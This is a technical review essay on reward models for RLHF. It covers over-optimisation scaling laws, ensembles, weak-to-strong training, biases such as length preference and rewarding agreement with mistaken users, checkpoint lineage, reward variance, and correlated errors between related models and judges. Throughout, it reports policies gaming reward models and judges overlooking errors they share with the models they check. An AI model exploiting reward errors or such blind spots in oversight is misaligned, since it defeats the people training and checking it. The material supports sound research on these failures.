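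The policy drifts towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including some that score highly only by mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likens this to selective inference, the statistical problem of testing a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it. Even random changes do some harm. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which replacing some of the words in the answers at random cut a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%.

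### An illustration with two reward models

The numbers in this example are invented, but they show how the reward model that does better on held-out comparisons can do worse in use. Suppose that for any prompt, the scores and the true quality of the policy's answers follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *c*. If someone draws two answers at random, the chance that the better one has the higher score is

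$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(c)}{\pi}$$

In best-of-*n*, the expected quality of the chosen answer, measured from the policy's average, is

$$\text{gain} = c \, \sigma \, m_n$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of true quality and *m_n* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution (1.77 for 16 draws). The gain is proportional to *c* because an answer whose score is *z* standard deviations above average has an expected quality only *cz* standard deviations above average.

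Reward model A fits its training source closely, and B is less accurate there but holds up better elsewhere:

| | *c* | Pairwise accuracy | Gain from best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, familiar prompts | 0.8 | 79.5% | 1.41*σ* |
| B, familiar prompts | 0.7 | 74.7% | 1.24*σ* |
| A, unfamiliar prompts | 0.3 | 59.7% | 0.53*σ* |
| B, unfamiliar prompts | 0.6 | 70.5% | 1.06*σ* |

Held-out comparisons contain only familiar prompts, so a builder who tests A and B on them picks A. If a share *u* of the prompts in use are unfamiliar, the average correlation is 0.8 − 0.5*u* for A and 0.7 − 0.1*u* for B. These are equal at *u* = 1/4, so B gives better answers once more than a quarter of the prompts are unfamiliar.

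Testing on the mixture of prompts the models will face mostly fixes this. A is more accurate than B until 31% of those prompts are unfamiliar, but B already gives better answers once the share passes 25%. The arcsine curve gets steeper as *c* approaches 1, so accuracy overstates A's advantage on familiar prompts.

The example assumes that quality varies equally on familiar and unfamiliar prompts. If answers to unfamiliar prompts vary more, B overtakes A sooner. The example also assumes that the builder measures accuracy against true quality, although real labels are noisy, and that *c* doesn't depend on which policy wrote the answers. The last assumption is doubtful, because *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found in experiments with public reward models that the reward model that raised true reward the most was different for different initial policies.

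A more basic simplification is that *c* stays the same however hard the builder selects. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse nearly the same case, in which the score equals true quality plus independent normal noise. Each extra point of score then brings *c*² points of true quality on average, which for A is 0.64 on familiar prompts and 0.09 on unfamiliar ones. Both are positive, so true quality could never fall as the score rose. It did fall in their experiments, so the errors of real reward models must be worse than independent normal noise.

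A single correlation also treats all errors alike. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes this objection to ranking accuracy, arguing that reward errors differ in how they affect policy training and that some do no harm.

### How optimisation exposes the errors

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would take a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they kept a tenth of these for validation. They trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

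The gold score rose at first and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, these formulas describe the gold score:

$$R_{best\text{-}of\text{-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{RL}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

*α* measures how fast true quality improves at first, and *β* measures how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. In best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and then declines. The KL divergence of best-of-*n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.8 for 16 answers and 10 for 60,000. The team chose the formula for the best-of-*n* gold score from runs of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to 60,000.

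For reinforcement learning, the same value of *α* fit proxies of every size, and only *β* changed. The policy therefore improved about equally fast at the start with every proxy, and the larger proxies reached better gold scores because they broke down later. Comparing the proxies after light optimisation would have shown little of this advantage.

In the best-of-*n* runs, the policy's weights never changed, so the candidates were similar to the answers in the comparisons. Even so, strong enough selection among these candidates picked out the ones that the proxy overrated.

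More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons changed nothing, while one pass over four times as many gave much better results.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the builder allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

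$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

Allowing the policy to move further improves it until the distance reaches ln *M*. Beyond that point, the comparisons contain too little information to guide the policy, and it risks over-optimisation. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on up to 300,000 comparisons. Under this formula, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling by only about 12%.

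Their theory also includes a quantity *p*, which represents how useful comparisons collected on one prompt are for another, and the ceiling depends on ln(*pM*). A starting checkpoint whose features carry over well between prompts might act like a larger *p*, which would have the same effect as more data. This is an inference from the theory, since the experiments varied the proxies' size but not their amount of post-training.

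The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation formula from reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes over-optimisation as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

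### Reward models that differ only in their pretraining

If a reward model's fit to human preferences predicted how well it withstands optimisation, builders would not need to consider separately how broadly it generalises. Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss, and found weak evidence for this. But all their reward models belonged to the GPT-3 family, so they did not test whether this holds for models with different pretraining.

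In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this. They pretrained T5, an older language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each checkpoint five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each size and task.

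The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy in judging summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when choosing the best of 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time, at every size. Reward models rated the chosen answers more highly if they shared a pretraining seed with the model that chose them. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreements.

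This is strong evidence that the starting checkpoint helps determine how a reward model behaves where the comparisons give no guidance, and that held-out accuracy can fail to reveal the difference. These checkpoints differed only in their random seed. Checkpoints from different developers or stages of training differ in much more, so their reward models would probably disagree at least as much. But the experiment doesn't show which checkpoint a builder should prefer, because no seed was better in principle than another.

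Combining the reward models reduced the damage. Eisenstein and colleagues averaged the scores of five reward models and used the average to choose among summaries. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summaries with those of the original policy:

| Judge used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
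| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons, so it might have shared some of their errors. The team therefore repeated the evaluation with a separate language model. Varied pretraining still had an advantage for summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly for chatbot answers.

Some errors were common to all the pretraining seeds. When the team trained a chatbot policy by reinforcement learning, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50% with three of the five reward models and with the ensemble. In the human comparisons, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers, so labelers showed no visible preference for them. Summaries doubled in length, though labelers had preferred only slightly longer ones. Averaging several reward models can catch only mistakes that they don't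 all share.

### Strong models trained on flawed labels

Human comparisons contain mistakes, since people can easily miss an error in a long proof or program. A reward model that fitted these labels perfectly would reproduce the mistakes, so an accurate one must sometimes rank answers differently from its training labels.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied when this happens. At OpenAI, they trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do, and measured the share of the gap that the imperfect labels recovered:

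$$PGR = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model is 60% accurate and the strong one could reach 75%, a strong model that reaches 66% after training on the weak labels has recovered 40% of the gap.

All the large models were base models from the same family as GPT-4. On 22 language-understanding tasks, they nearly always outperformed the model that had labelled their data, and the largest often recovered more than half the gap. On OpenAI's comparisons for training ChatGPT, they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%.

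A capable base model does not automatically make a good reward model when the labels are poor, because the labels don't reliably draw out whatever knowledge it has. The team found signs that the large models were copying errors in the labels. When the weak model was much weaker than the large one, the large model's reward-modelling accuracy rose early in training, then fell before it had finished one pass over the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, that strong models should not be trained too long on weak labels. This is another reason to train reward models lightly.

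Burns and colleagues tested one remedy that is relevant to the choice of checkpoint. Before training the base models on the weak labels, they trained them to predict the text of the conversations in the comparison data, including the answers that people had ranked worst, without showing the rankings. This raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 points, even after the team accounted for the improvement it also produced in models trained on correct labels. Like SFT, this step exposes the model to an assistant's answers, so the result supports the view that a reward model gains from reading such conversations before it learns to judge them, but it is not evidence about preference tuning.

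The experiments also test whether a base model already has the features a judge needs in a usable form. On a subset of the language tasks, the team used correct labels to train only a linear classifier, much like a reward head, on the model's frozen features. Its accuracy averaged 72%, compared with 82% when they trained the whole model. When they first trained the whole model on weak labels and then fitted the classifier with correct ones, it reached 78%. Training on flawed labels had made the correct labels easier to predict from the features, even though the models' own outputs repeated some of the mistakes.

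The study measured only accuracy. Burns and colleagues list as an open question whether a reward model trained this way would withstand optimisation by reinforcement learning.

### Shortcuts in current reward models

The studies of over-optimisation and ensembles from 2022 and 2023 used reward models that are now obsolete. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) examines five public reward models for shortcuts, four of them at or near the top of *RewardBench 2*. A shortcut is a feature, such as length, that predicts the preferred answer in the training data but doesn't make an answer better.

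One test for length bias used school maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a correct answer padded to more than twice the length. The oldest reward model, built on the 2021-era model DeBERTa, favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

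All five reward models also penalised hedging. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Given two wrong answers, they preferred the confident one. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

Three of the Skywork team's reward models shared a training pipeline but started from different language models, which makes them useful for comparing initialisations. The table shows how often each reward model favoured a user's suggested answer on questions it could answer correctly without a suggestion. The last column shows the correlation between the confidence level the reward model preferred an answer to state and whether the answer it chose was correct, so higher is better.

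| Reward model | Sided with a wrong user | Sided with a correct user | Confidence correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, from Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% | 0.07 |
| Skywork, from Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% | 0.18 |
| Skywork, from Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% | 0.35 |
| Allen Institute, from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 58% | 99.6% | 0.27 |
| OpenAssistant, from DeBERTa | 63% | 60% | 0.00 |

Of the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models, the one built on Qwen agreed with mistaken users less often, but the one built on Llama was much better at matching confidence to correctness. Neither was better overall. They had different weaknesses after the same preference training, which fits the evidence from pretraining seeds.

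Training data and method also mattered, and they seem to have affected agreement with users more than the base model did. The two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B differed by 27 points in how often they sided with a wrong user, while the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models differed by 7. Someone trying to reduce flattery would probably gain more from better comparison data than from switching between Llama and Qwen.

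Some shortcuts are easy to remove after training. Fein and colleagues took the hidden representations of long and short correct answers, computed the average of each group, and scaled the difference between the averages to a vector *v* of length 1. They then subtracted the part of every representation that lies along *v*:

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\, v$$

The reward head no longer receives that direction as input, so it can't use it. This reduced the biases for length and hedging, and reduced position bias in some models. After the correction for length, average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method did not work for the bias towards agreeing with users. Any correction that reduced a reward model's preference for agreeing with mistaken users also reduced its preference for agreeing with correct ones, because the features overlap.

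Removing one shortcut can also lead the policy to exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tested the same length correction on five reward models. The correction improved the choice of chat answers for four of them but worsened it for the Allen Institute's model, which had a length-corrected win rate of 46.2%. On maths problems, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points for three of the four improved models.

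### Where human judgement is the target

The argument so far assumes that true quality exists apart from what people prefer, which is reasonable for mathematics and code. But people's judgement is the target for tone, humour, literary taste, what counts as polite in a particular country, and how one user likes to receive bad news. A reward model whose scores contradicted its labelers on these questions would be wrong, so fit to human preferences should take priority there.

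Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then scored the answers with nine well-regarded reward models. They turned each reward model's scores into a preference dataset and used it to train a copy of the same Llama model with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the resulting policies blind, casting 12,190 votes.

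Before this, the team had tested the reward models in two ways. They measured the models' agreement with 16,038 existing votes from Chatbot Arena, and how well the models told correct answers from incorrect ones in general knowledge, maths, science, code and instruction following. Agreement with human votes predicted the final ranking better than the ability to identify correct answers did.

A reward model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to the popularity of the policy it trains. InternLM2-7B-Reward picked the correct program in only 44% of pairs on the coding test, worse than guessing, yet it produced the third most popular of the nine policies. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which started from a nearly pure base model and once led RewardBench, produced the least popular. That policy scored 1,172 on the Arena's scale, compared with 1,178 for the Llama model before any of this training,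 a difference within the margin of error.

Human votes decided the outcome, so a test made of votes from the same website had an advantage. When Frick and colleagues corrected the final ranking for style, that test became slightly less predictive, while the correctness tests predicted as well as before. The experiment also used DPO on a fixed set of answers, which gives the trained model less opportunity to exploit a reward model's errors than a long run of reinforcement learning would.

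The winning measure was agreement with the people who would later judge the policy. This is also not quite the same as fit in the sense used here, which is agreement with held-out comparisons from each reward model's own training data. A builder whose labelers differ from the eventual users could have excellent fit and still produce an unpopular policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that high held-out accuracy can hide systematic failure for a minority of raters.

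Breadth mattered even in this experiment. The team split the human votes into categories such as hard prompts, coding and maths, and found that a reward model's results in its weaker categories predicted the popularity of the policy trained with it better than its average result did. They suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any area during training.

A broad starting checkpoint also has value leanings. Christian and colleagues asked ten reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The ten highest-scoring words for Gemma-based reward models included an average of five about relationships, such as "love", and none about individual achievement or freedom. For Llama-based ones, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. The same leanings appeared in the word probabilities of both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned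 models, so choosing the base version over the aligned one would not have avoided them. A builder who cares about such values has to collect comparisons that address them, and Christian and colleagues found the leanings surprisingly durable even then.

Personalisation is harder, because one user supplies very few comparisons. A reward model can't learn to fit that user's preferences from so few examples unless its initial checkpoint already represents the relevant differences in style. The domain experiments by Cheng and colleagues also suggest that broad training can improve fit, because LLaMA learned the preferences of specific fields better after training on general comparisons.

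### What tips the balance

Researchers have tested the amount of preference data more thoroughly than any other condition. Instruction training, forum pretraining and hidden-state regularisation all helped more when comparisons were scarce, so a reward model trained on few comparisons depends most on what its starting checkpoint has already learned.

Noisy labels should have a similar effect, because they specify the target less clearly. This is still an inference, since Burns and colleagues trained on flawed labels but started only from base models, and Aouad and colleagues found that their formula still held with noisy labels but didn't vary the training stage.

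Stronger optimisation moves the policy further from the comparisons the reward model was trained on. A builder who only picks the best of four answers can rely mostly on fit, whereas a long run of reinforcement learning needs a reward model that is accurate well beyond its data. Eisenstein and colleagues compared reward models with different pretraining seeds and found that they disagreed more as optimisation increased. None of these studies compared over-optimisation in reward models built from the base and aligned versions of the same model, which would be the most useful experiment for a builder choosing between them.

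Unfamiliar prompts also make breadth more valuable, but it doesn't follow that the builder should start from a base model. *RewardBench 2* is largely a test of breadth, because its prompts and answers come from outside the reward models' training data. Malik and colleagues got better results on it from post-trained checkpoints than from base ones. Neither their study nor *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* varied how unfamiliar the prompts were, so the advantage could still shrink or reverse on prompts further from ordinary chat.

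Whether the target is objective affects the choice of both data and checkpoint. WorldPM's results suggest that a broad extra training stage helps more with technical judging than with judging taste. The evidence on checkpoints is thinner, but the maths scores that Malik and colleagues reported support choosing a model family that is strong in the subject before deciding between base and instruct. Where a program or an answer key can establish correctness, the builder can also train a verifier on correct and incorrect answers without using human preferences.

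## Whether the reward model should share the policy's training history

A reward model scores the answers of a particular policy, which has its own training history, but builders usually compare starting checkpoints without considering that policy. Malik and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether the two models' training histories should match. In their experiments, reward models from the policy's own lineage worked best for reinforcement learning, while those from a different lineage worked best for choosing among finished answers.

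### One policy and seventeen reward models

The policy in the 17 PPO runs was Tülu 3 8B SFT, which started at 54.1 on nine standard tasks. Malik and colleagues used prompts from the Tülu preference data and kept the best checkpoint they found across several training settings. For best-of-16, the original policy wrote the candidate answers, to prompts from seven tests. "Benchmark" in the table means *RewardBench 2*, and a range covers several reward models of the same kind:

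| Reward model started from | Comparisons used | Benchmark | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu SFT | Tülu | 49.8–60.0 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.6 |
| Tülu SFT | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Tülu RL | Tülu and Skywork | 64.8–68.7 | 59.8–59.9 | 51.7–52.4 |
| Tülu SFT | Skywork | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| Llama Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 71.9–72.9 | 54.5–55.8 | 55.7–56.4 |
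| Tülu SFT, deliberately poor | Tülu, with flipped labels | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |

The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

PPO with the nine Tülu-based reward models in the first three rows brought the policy to about the level of the Allen Institute's DPO model, which scored 60.3. The three reward models based on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking from 16 answers, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. One of the deliberately poor reward models, with a benchmark score of 42.0, produced a policy as good as the best one trained with a Llama Instruct reward model.

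Some of these reward models differ in several ways at once, but two initialised from Tülu SFT and one from Llama Instruct were trained on the same comparisons, with the same learning rate and number of passes. The policy reached 59.5 and 60.3 with the Tülu-based reward models and 56.4 with the Llama-based one, less than half of the improvement. In best-of-16, the Llama-based reward model did better, scoring 54.7 against 53.6 and 53.0.

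Pretraining can't explain the gap, because Tülu SFT and Llama Instruct share a base model and differ only in post-training. The reward model also doesn't have to start from exactly the same checkpoint as the policy. The two reward models from Tülu RL, a later stage of the same recipe, worked about as well as those from Tülu SFT.

Malik and colleagues did not run PPO with any reward model that started from the base model, which is the most important gap in the experiment for anyone choosing between a base and an aligned checkpoint. The base model is an ancestor of this policy and has none of Meta's post-training, which could conflict with the Allen Institute's, so it might make a compatible reward model. It might also fail because it has never been trained on anything like the policy's answers.

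A mismatch in prompts also did harm but was easier to fix. The policy scored 57.0 and 58.5 when trained with reward models that were initialised from Tülu SFT and had learned only from Skywork's comparisons. Adding the Tülu comparisons, which covered the prompts used in PPO, raised the score to 60.4. The Llama-based reward models were also trained on the Tülu comparisons, but this did not close their gap.

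Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for RLHF should come from the same lineage as the policy. That is a broad rule to draw from one policy and two post-training recipes. They left out other model families because PPO is complicated to implement when the reward model and the policy use different tokenizers.

A reward model from a different family can still help. In experiments by Dou and colleagues, Llama 3.1 gained 9.0 points when trained with POLAR and about 2.3 with WorldPM, which started from Qwen2.5. The InternLM2 reward model also worked well with a Llama policy in the experiment by Frick and colleagues, though the way they used DPO is closer to best-of-*n* than to PPO. A mismatch seems to make reinforcement learning less effective, but not always useless.

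### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A possible mechanism is the effect of reward variance described in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make an answer likelier when it scores above the policy's average, so the policy hardly changes if its usual answers all score nearly the same. The variance equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two of the policy's answers:

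$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\right]$$

The paper proves a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. With the variance *V* averaged over the training prompts, the time grows at least as fast as

$$V^{-1/3}$$

A thousandfold fall in variance therefore raises the minimum time tenfold, other things equal. Researchers already knew that low variance makes the gradient small. The proof adds that the higher derivatives are also small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly during training. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

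A second theorem shows that accuracy gives little protection against this. In the extreme case, the policy improves arbitrarily slowly with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, but quickly with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The second reward model scores one good answer far above all others, so the policy quickly learns to write that answer and the errors in ranking the rest hardly matter.

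According to a third theorem, the better teacher depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model gives one good answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0. The reward variance is 0.25 for a policy that already produces this answer half the time, but about 0.001 for a policy that produces it once in a thousand attempts, and the second policy's minimum training time is about six times as long. Another reward model that rewards a different good answer could work for the second policy and fail for the first, and this can happen even when both policies start out equally good.

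The proofs of the second and third theorems assume a simplified policy in which each possible answer has its own parameter. Real language models share parameters between answers, so the paper also tests the idea by experiment. Its main test used a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family as the policy and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement.

All the trained reward models started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy. They differed in what share of their training prompts came with pairs of the policy's own answers, labelled by ArmoRM. The other prompts had answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. The researchers also took ArmoRM's scores and squeezed them together without changing their order, which gave a perfectly accurate reward model with little variance. They put all the scores on a common scale before measuring:

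| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

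Training with the squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes over the data, training with one of the trained reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM's own scores, even though ArmoRM's scores were the measure of true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

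After one pass, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy had a correlation of −0.40. The average of the two had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation for accuracy is not a general result.

The table also shows that sharing the policy's starting checkpoint does not guarantee that a reward model will be a good teacher. All of these reward models shared it, yet their variance ranged from 0.314 to 0.630 depending on the comparisons they were trained on. The reward model with no training on the policy's answers did best on the outside data and worst on the answers it would have to score.

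In the paper's other experiment, the best of four public reward models varied among Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies. The one built on Gemma 2B had the highest variance with every policy, and the score it gave rose the most in training. High variance speeds up learning whether or not the reward model is accurate. This one was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match.

### Whether variance explains the mismatch

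The results from Malik and colleagues fit this theory well in one respect. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-*n*, and the Llama-based reward models ranked the Tülu policy's answers more accurately than any others did. With PPO, the policy ended near its starting score of 54.1. The theory would predict this if the reward models' scores for those answers were also close together, because PPO would then have made slow progress.

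But Malik and colleagues report no variances, so this remains a conjecture. They did rerun PPO with the Llama-based reward models after lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained. This change gives PPO's objective the same optimum as multiplying every reward by about 1.5. The Llama-based reward models therefore did not fail merely because their scores were a third too small, though a larger shortfall is still possible.

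Another explanation is over-optimisation. A reward model from another lineage might score the original policy's answers accurately, but give high scores to new kinds of bad answers once PPO has changed the policy. The training curves would look different under the two explanations. The reward model's score would have risen slowly if variance was the problem, whereas it would have climbed while task results stayed flat if the policy was exploiting errors.

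The two uses also applied the reward models to different prompts. In best-of-16, they scored answers to the test questions. In PPO, they scored answers to prompts from the Tülu data, and the policy then had to generalise to the test questions. A reward model could therefore do well in best-of-16 and poorly in PPO without any difference in variance.

Whatever the mechanism, Malik and colleagues sensibly advise taking the recipe of the top reward model on a leaderboard instead of its weights. A builder with an SFT policy would apply that recipe to the policy's own checkpoint. The Pythia experiment suggests including comparisons between the policy's own answers. Before starting a full reinforcement-learning run, the builder could also score several answers to each of a few hundred prompts with each candidate reward model, then compare the variance of the scores on a common scale. For best-of-*n*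 alone, no evidence supports requiring a matching lineage, so the most accurate reward model is the natural choice.

### A preference for the family's own answers

A reward model that shares the policy's training history may overrate answers that resemble what its own starting checkpoint would have written. Malik and colleagues tested for this by having their reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Different reward models use different scales, so the team converted the scores for each prompt into ranks.

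Reward models built on Tülu, Llama Instruct or Qwen ranked answers from their own model family higher than reward models built on the other two families did. The differences were slight but statistically significant, and they remained when the team separated the reward models by training data. Because every reward model ranked the same answers, differences in the answers' quality can't explain the pattern.

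The training data also had an effect. Reward models trained on the Tülu comparisons, some of which contain answers from Tülu SFT, favoured Tülu's answers more than reward models trained on the Skywork comparisons did.

If a reward model adds the same bonus to every answer from its own model family, the bonus cancels out when all the candidates come from one policy, as they do in best-of-*n* and PPO. It doesn't cancel when a builder uses the reward model to compare policies from different families or to choose training examples from several models, and it can then change which policy or example scores highest.

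The bonus could also vary with how closely an answer matches the family's style. A Llama-based reward model would then push a Tülu policy towards writing like Llama Instruct, which might partly explain the poor PPO results, though nobody has tested this.

### Evidence that related models share errors

A more serious worry is that a policy and its reward model could make the same mistakes. If both had learned the same false claim, the policy would output it, the reward model would give it a high score, and training would make the policy repeat it more often. The direct evidence that related language models share errors comes from models that answer questions or are prompted to act as judges, not from a policy paired with a trained reward model.

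The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong, using multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. Pairs of models agreed 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% for random choices, and 60% of the time on the second, compared with 33%.

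On the larger leaderboard, models from the same developer agreed 6.6 points more often, and models that also shared an architecture agreed a further 7.6 points more often. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more often. On the smaller leaderboard, that difference was about 13 points, while the difference for a shared developer was only 2.2. A builder who picks a strong reward model from another company to avoid shared errors may therefore gain less independence than expected.

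Kim and colleagues also tested how this affects evaluation by using one model as a judge and grading the others against its answers. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially large for some models from the judge's own developer.

Two other papers extend the finding to different kinds of judging. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures the overlap in models' mistakes, adjusted for chance, and finds that language-model judges give higher scores to models more similar to themselves. It also finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. When a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels, much of its improvement comes from differences in what the two models know, which is an argument for using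 a teacher that differs somewhat from the student.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied prompted judges that decide whether a solution is correct. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much a judge helps when a solver keeps trying until the judge accepts:

$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are correct} - \text{solver's accuracy}$$

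If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers that the judge accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. The gain was largest when judges checked solvers from other families, smaller within their own family and smallest on their own answers. Better problem solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Lu and colleagues counted the base and post-trained versions of a model as separate families, so "other families" includes some judge-solver pairs with the same pretraining.

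Shared errors probably explain only part of this pattern. A strong model's wrong answers come mostly from hard problems, where any judge would struggle, while the other solvers it judges are often weaker and make more obvious mistakes. A solver that is right most of the time also leaves little room for improvement. Some recent models already check their work as they write, so a second check by the same model may add little. Lu and colleagues found signs of such checking in 96% of Qwen3's answers but only 1–2% of Llama 3's.

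Changing the type of judge doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language-model judges with two cheaper judges called decision models, each from a different vendor. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper lists several possible causes, including shared training data, overly literal reading and unstated conventions in the human labels, but its data can't distinguish between them. If the labels are at fault, some of the judgments counted as errors were correct.

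For trained reward models, the closest evidence comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that reward models with a common pretraining seed tend to overrate the same answers. This shows that reward models can share errors with each other, not whether they share errors with the policy. A direct test would collect one policy's confidently wrong answers and count how often each of several reward models from different lineages prefers them to correct ones.

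A reward model related to the policy seems to train it more effectively, but a related judge is worse at detecting the policy's mistakes. A builder can therefore train with a reward model from the policy's lineage and check the result with one from another lineage. Because strong models tend to make similar mistakes, the check should also include some questions with known answers or new human judgements.

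### Values inherited from pretraining

Related models can share leanings as well as errors. Christian and colleagues compared their ten Gemma- and Llama-based reward models using exhaustive token search, which scores every token in the vocabulary as an answer and so finds the best and worst one-word answers without sampling. For their main comparison, they used 54 versions of questions about the best or worst thing in the world and scored nouns from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled.

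The dictionary covers two dimensions. *Agency* is about pursuing individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". *Communion* is about relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher as answers to "the best thing" than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing", as expected if it reflects values and not just word frequency. The difference was moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

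From a second dictionary, of moral terms, the Llama-based reward models favoured words about authority and fairness as answers to the positive questions, while the Gemma-based ones favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. The results for the negative questions were less consistent.

The same difference appears in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, both pretrained and instruct. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the statistical effect was somewhat stronger in the instruct versions (*F* = 58.3) than in the pretrained ones (*F* = 43.2), but the team did not report testing whether post-training had increased it.

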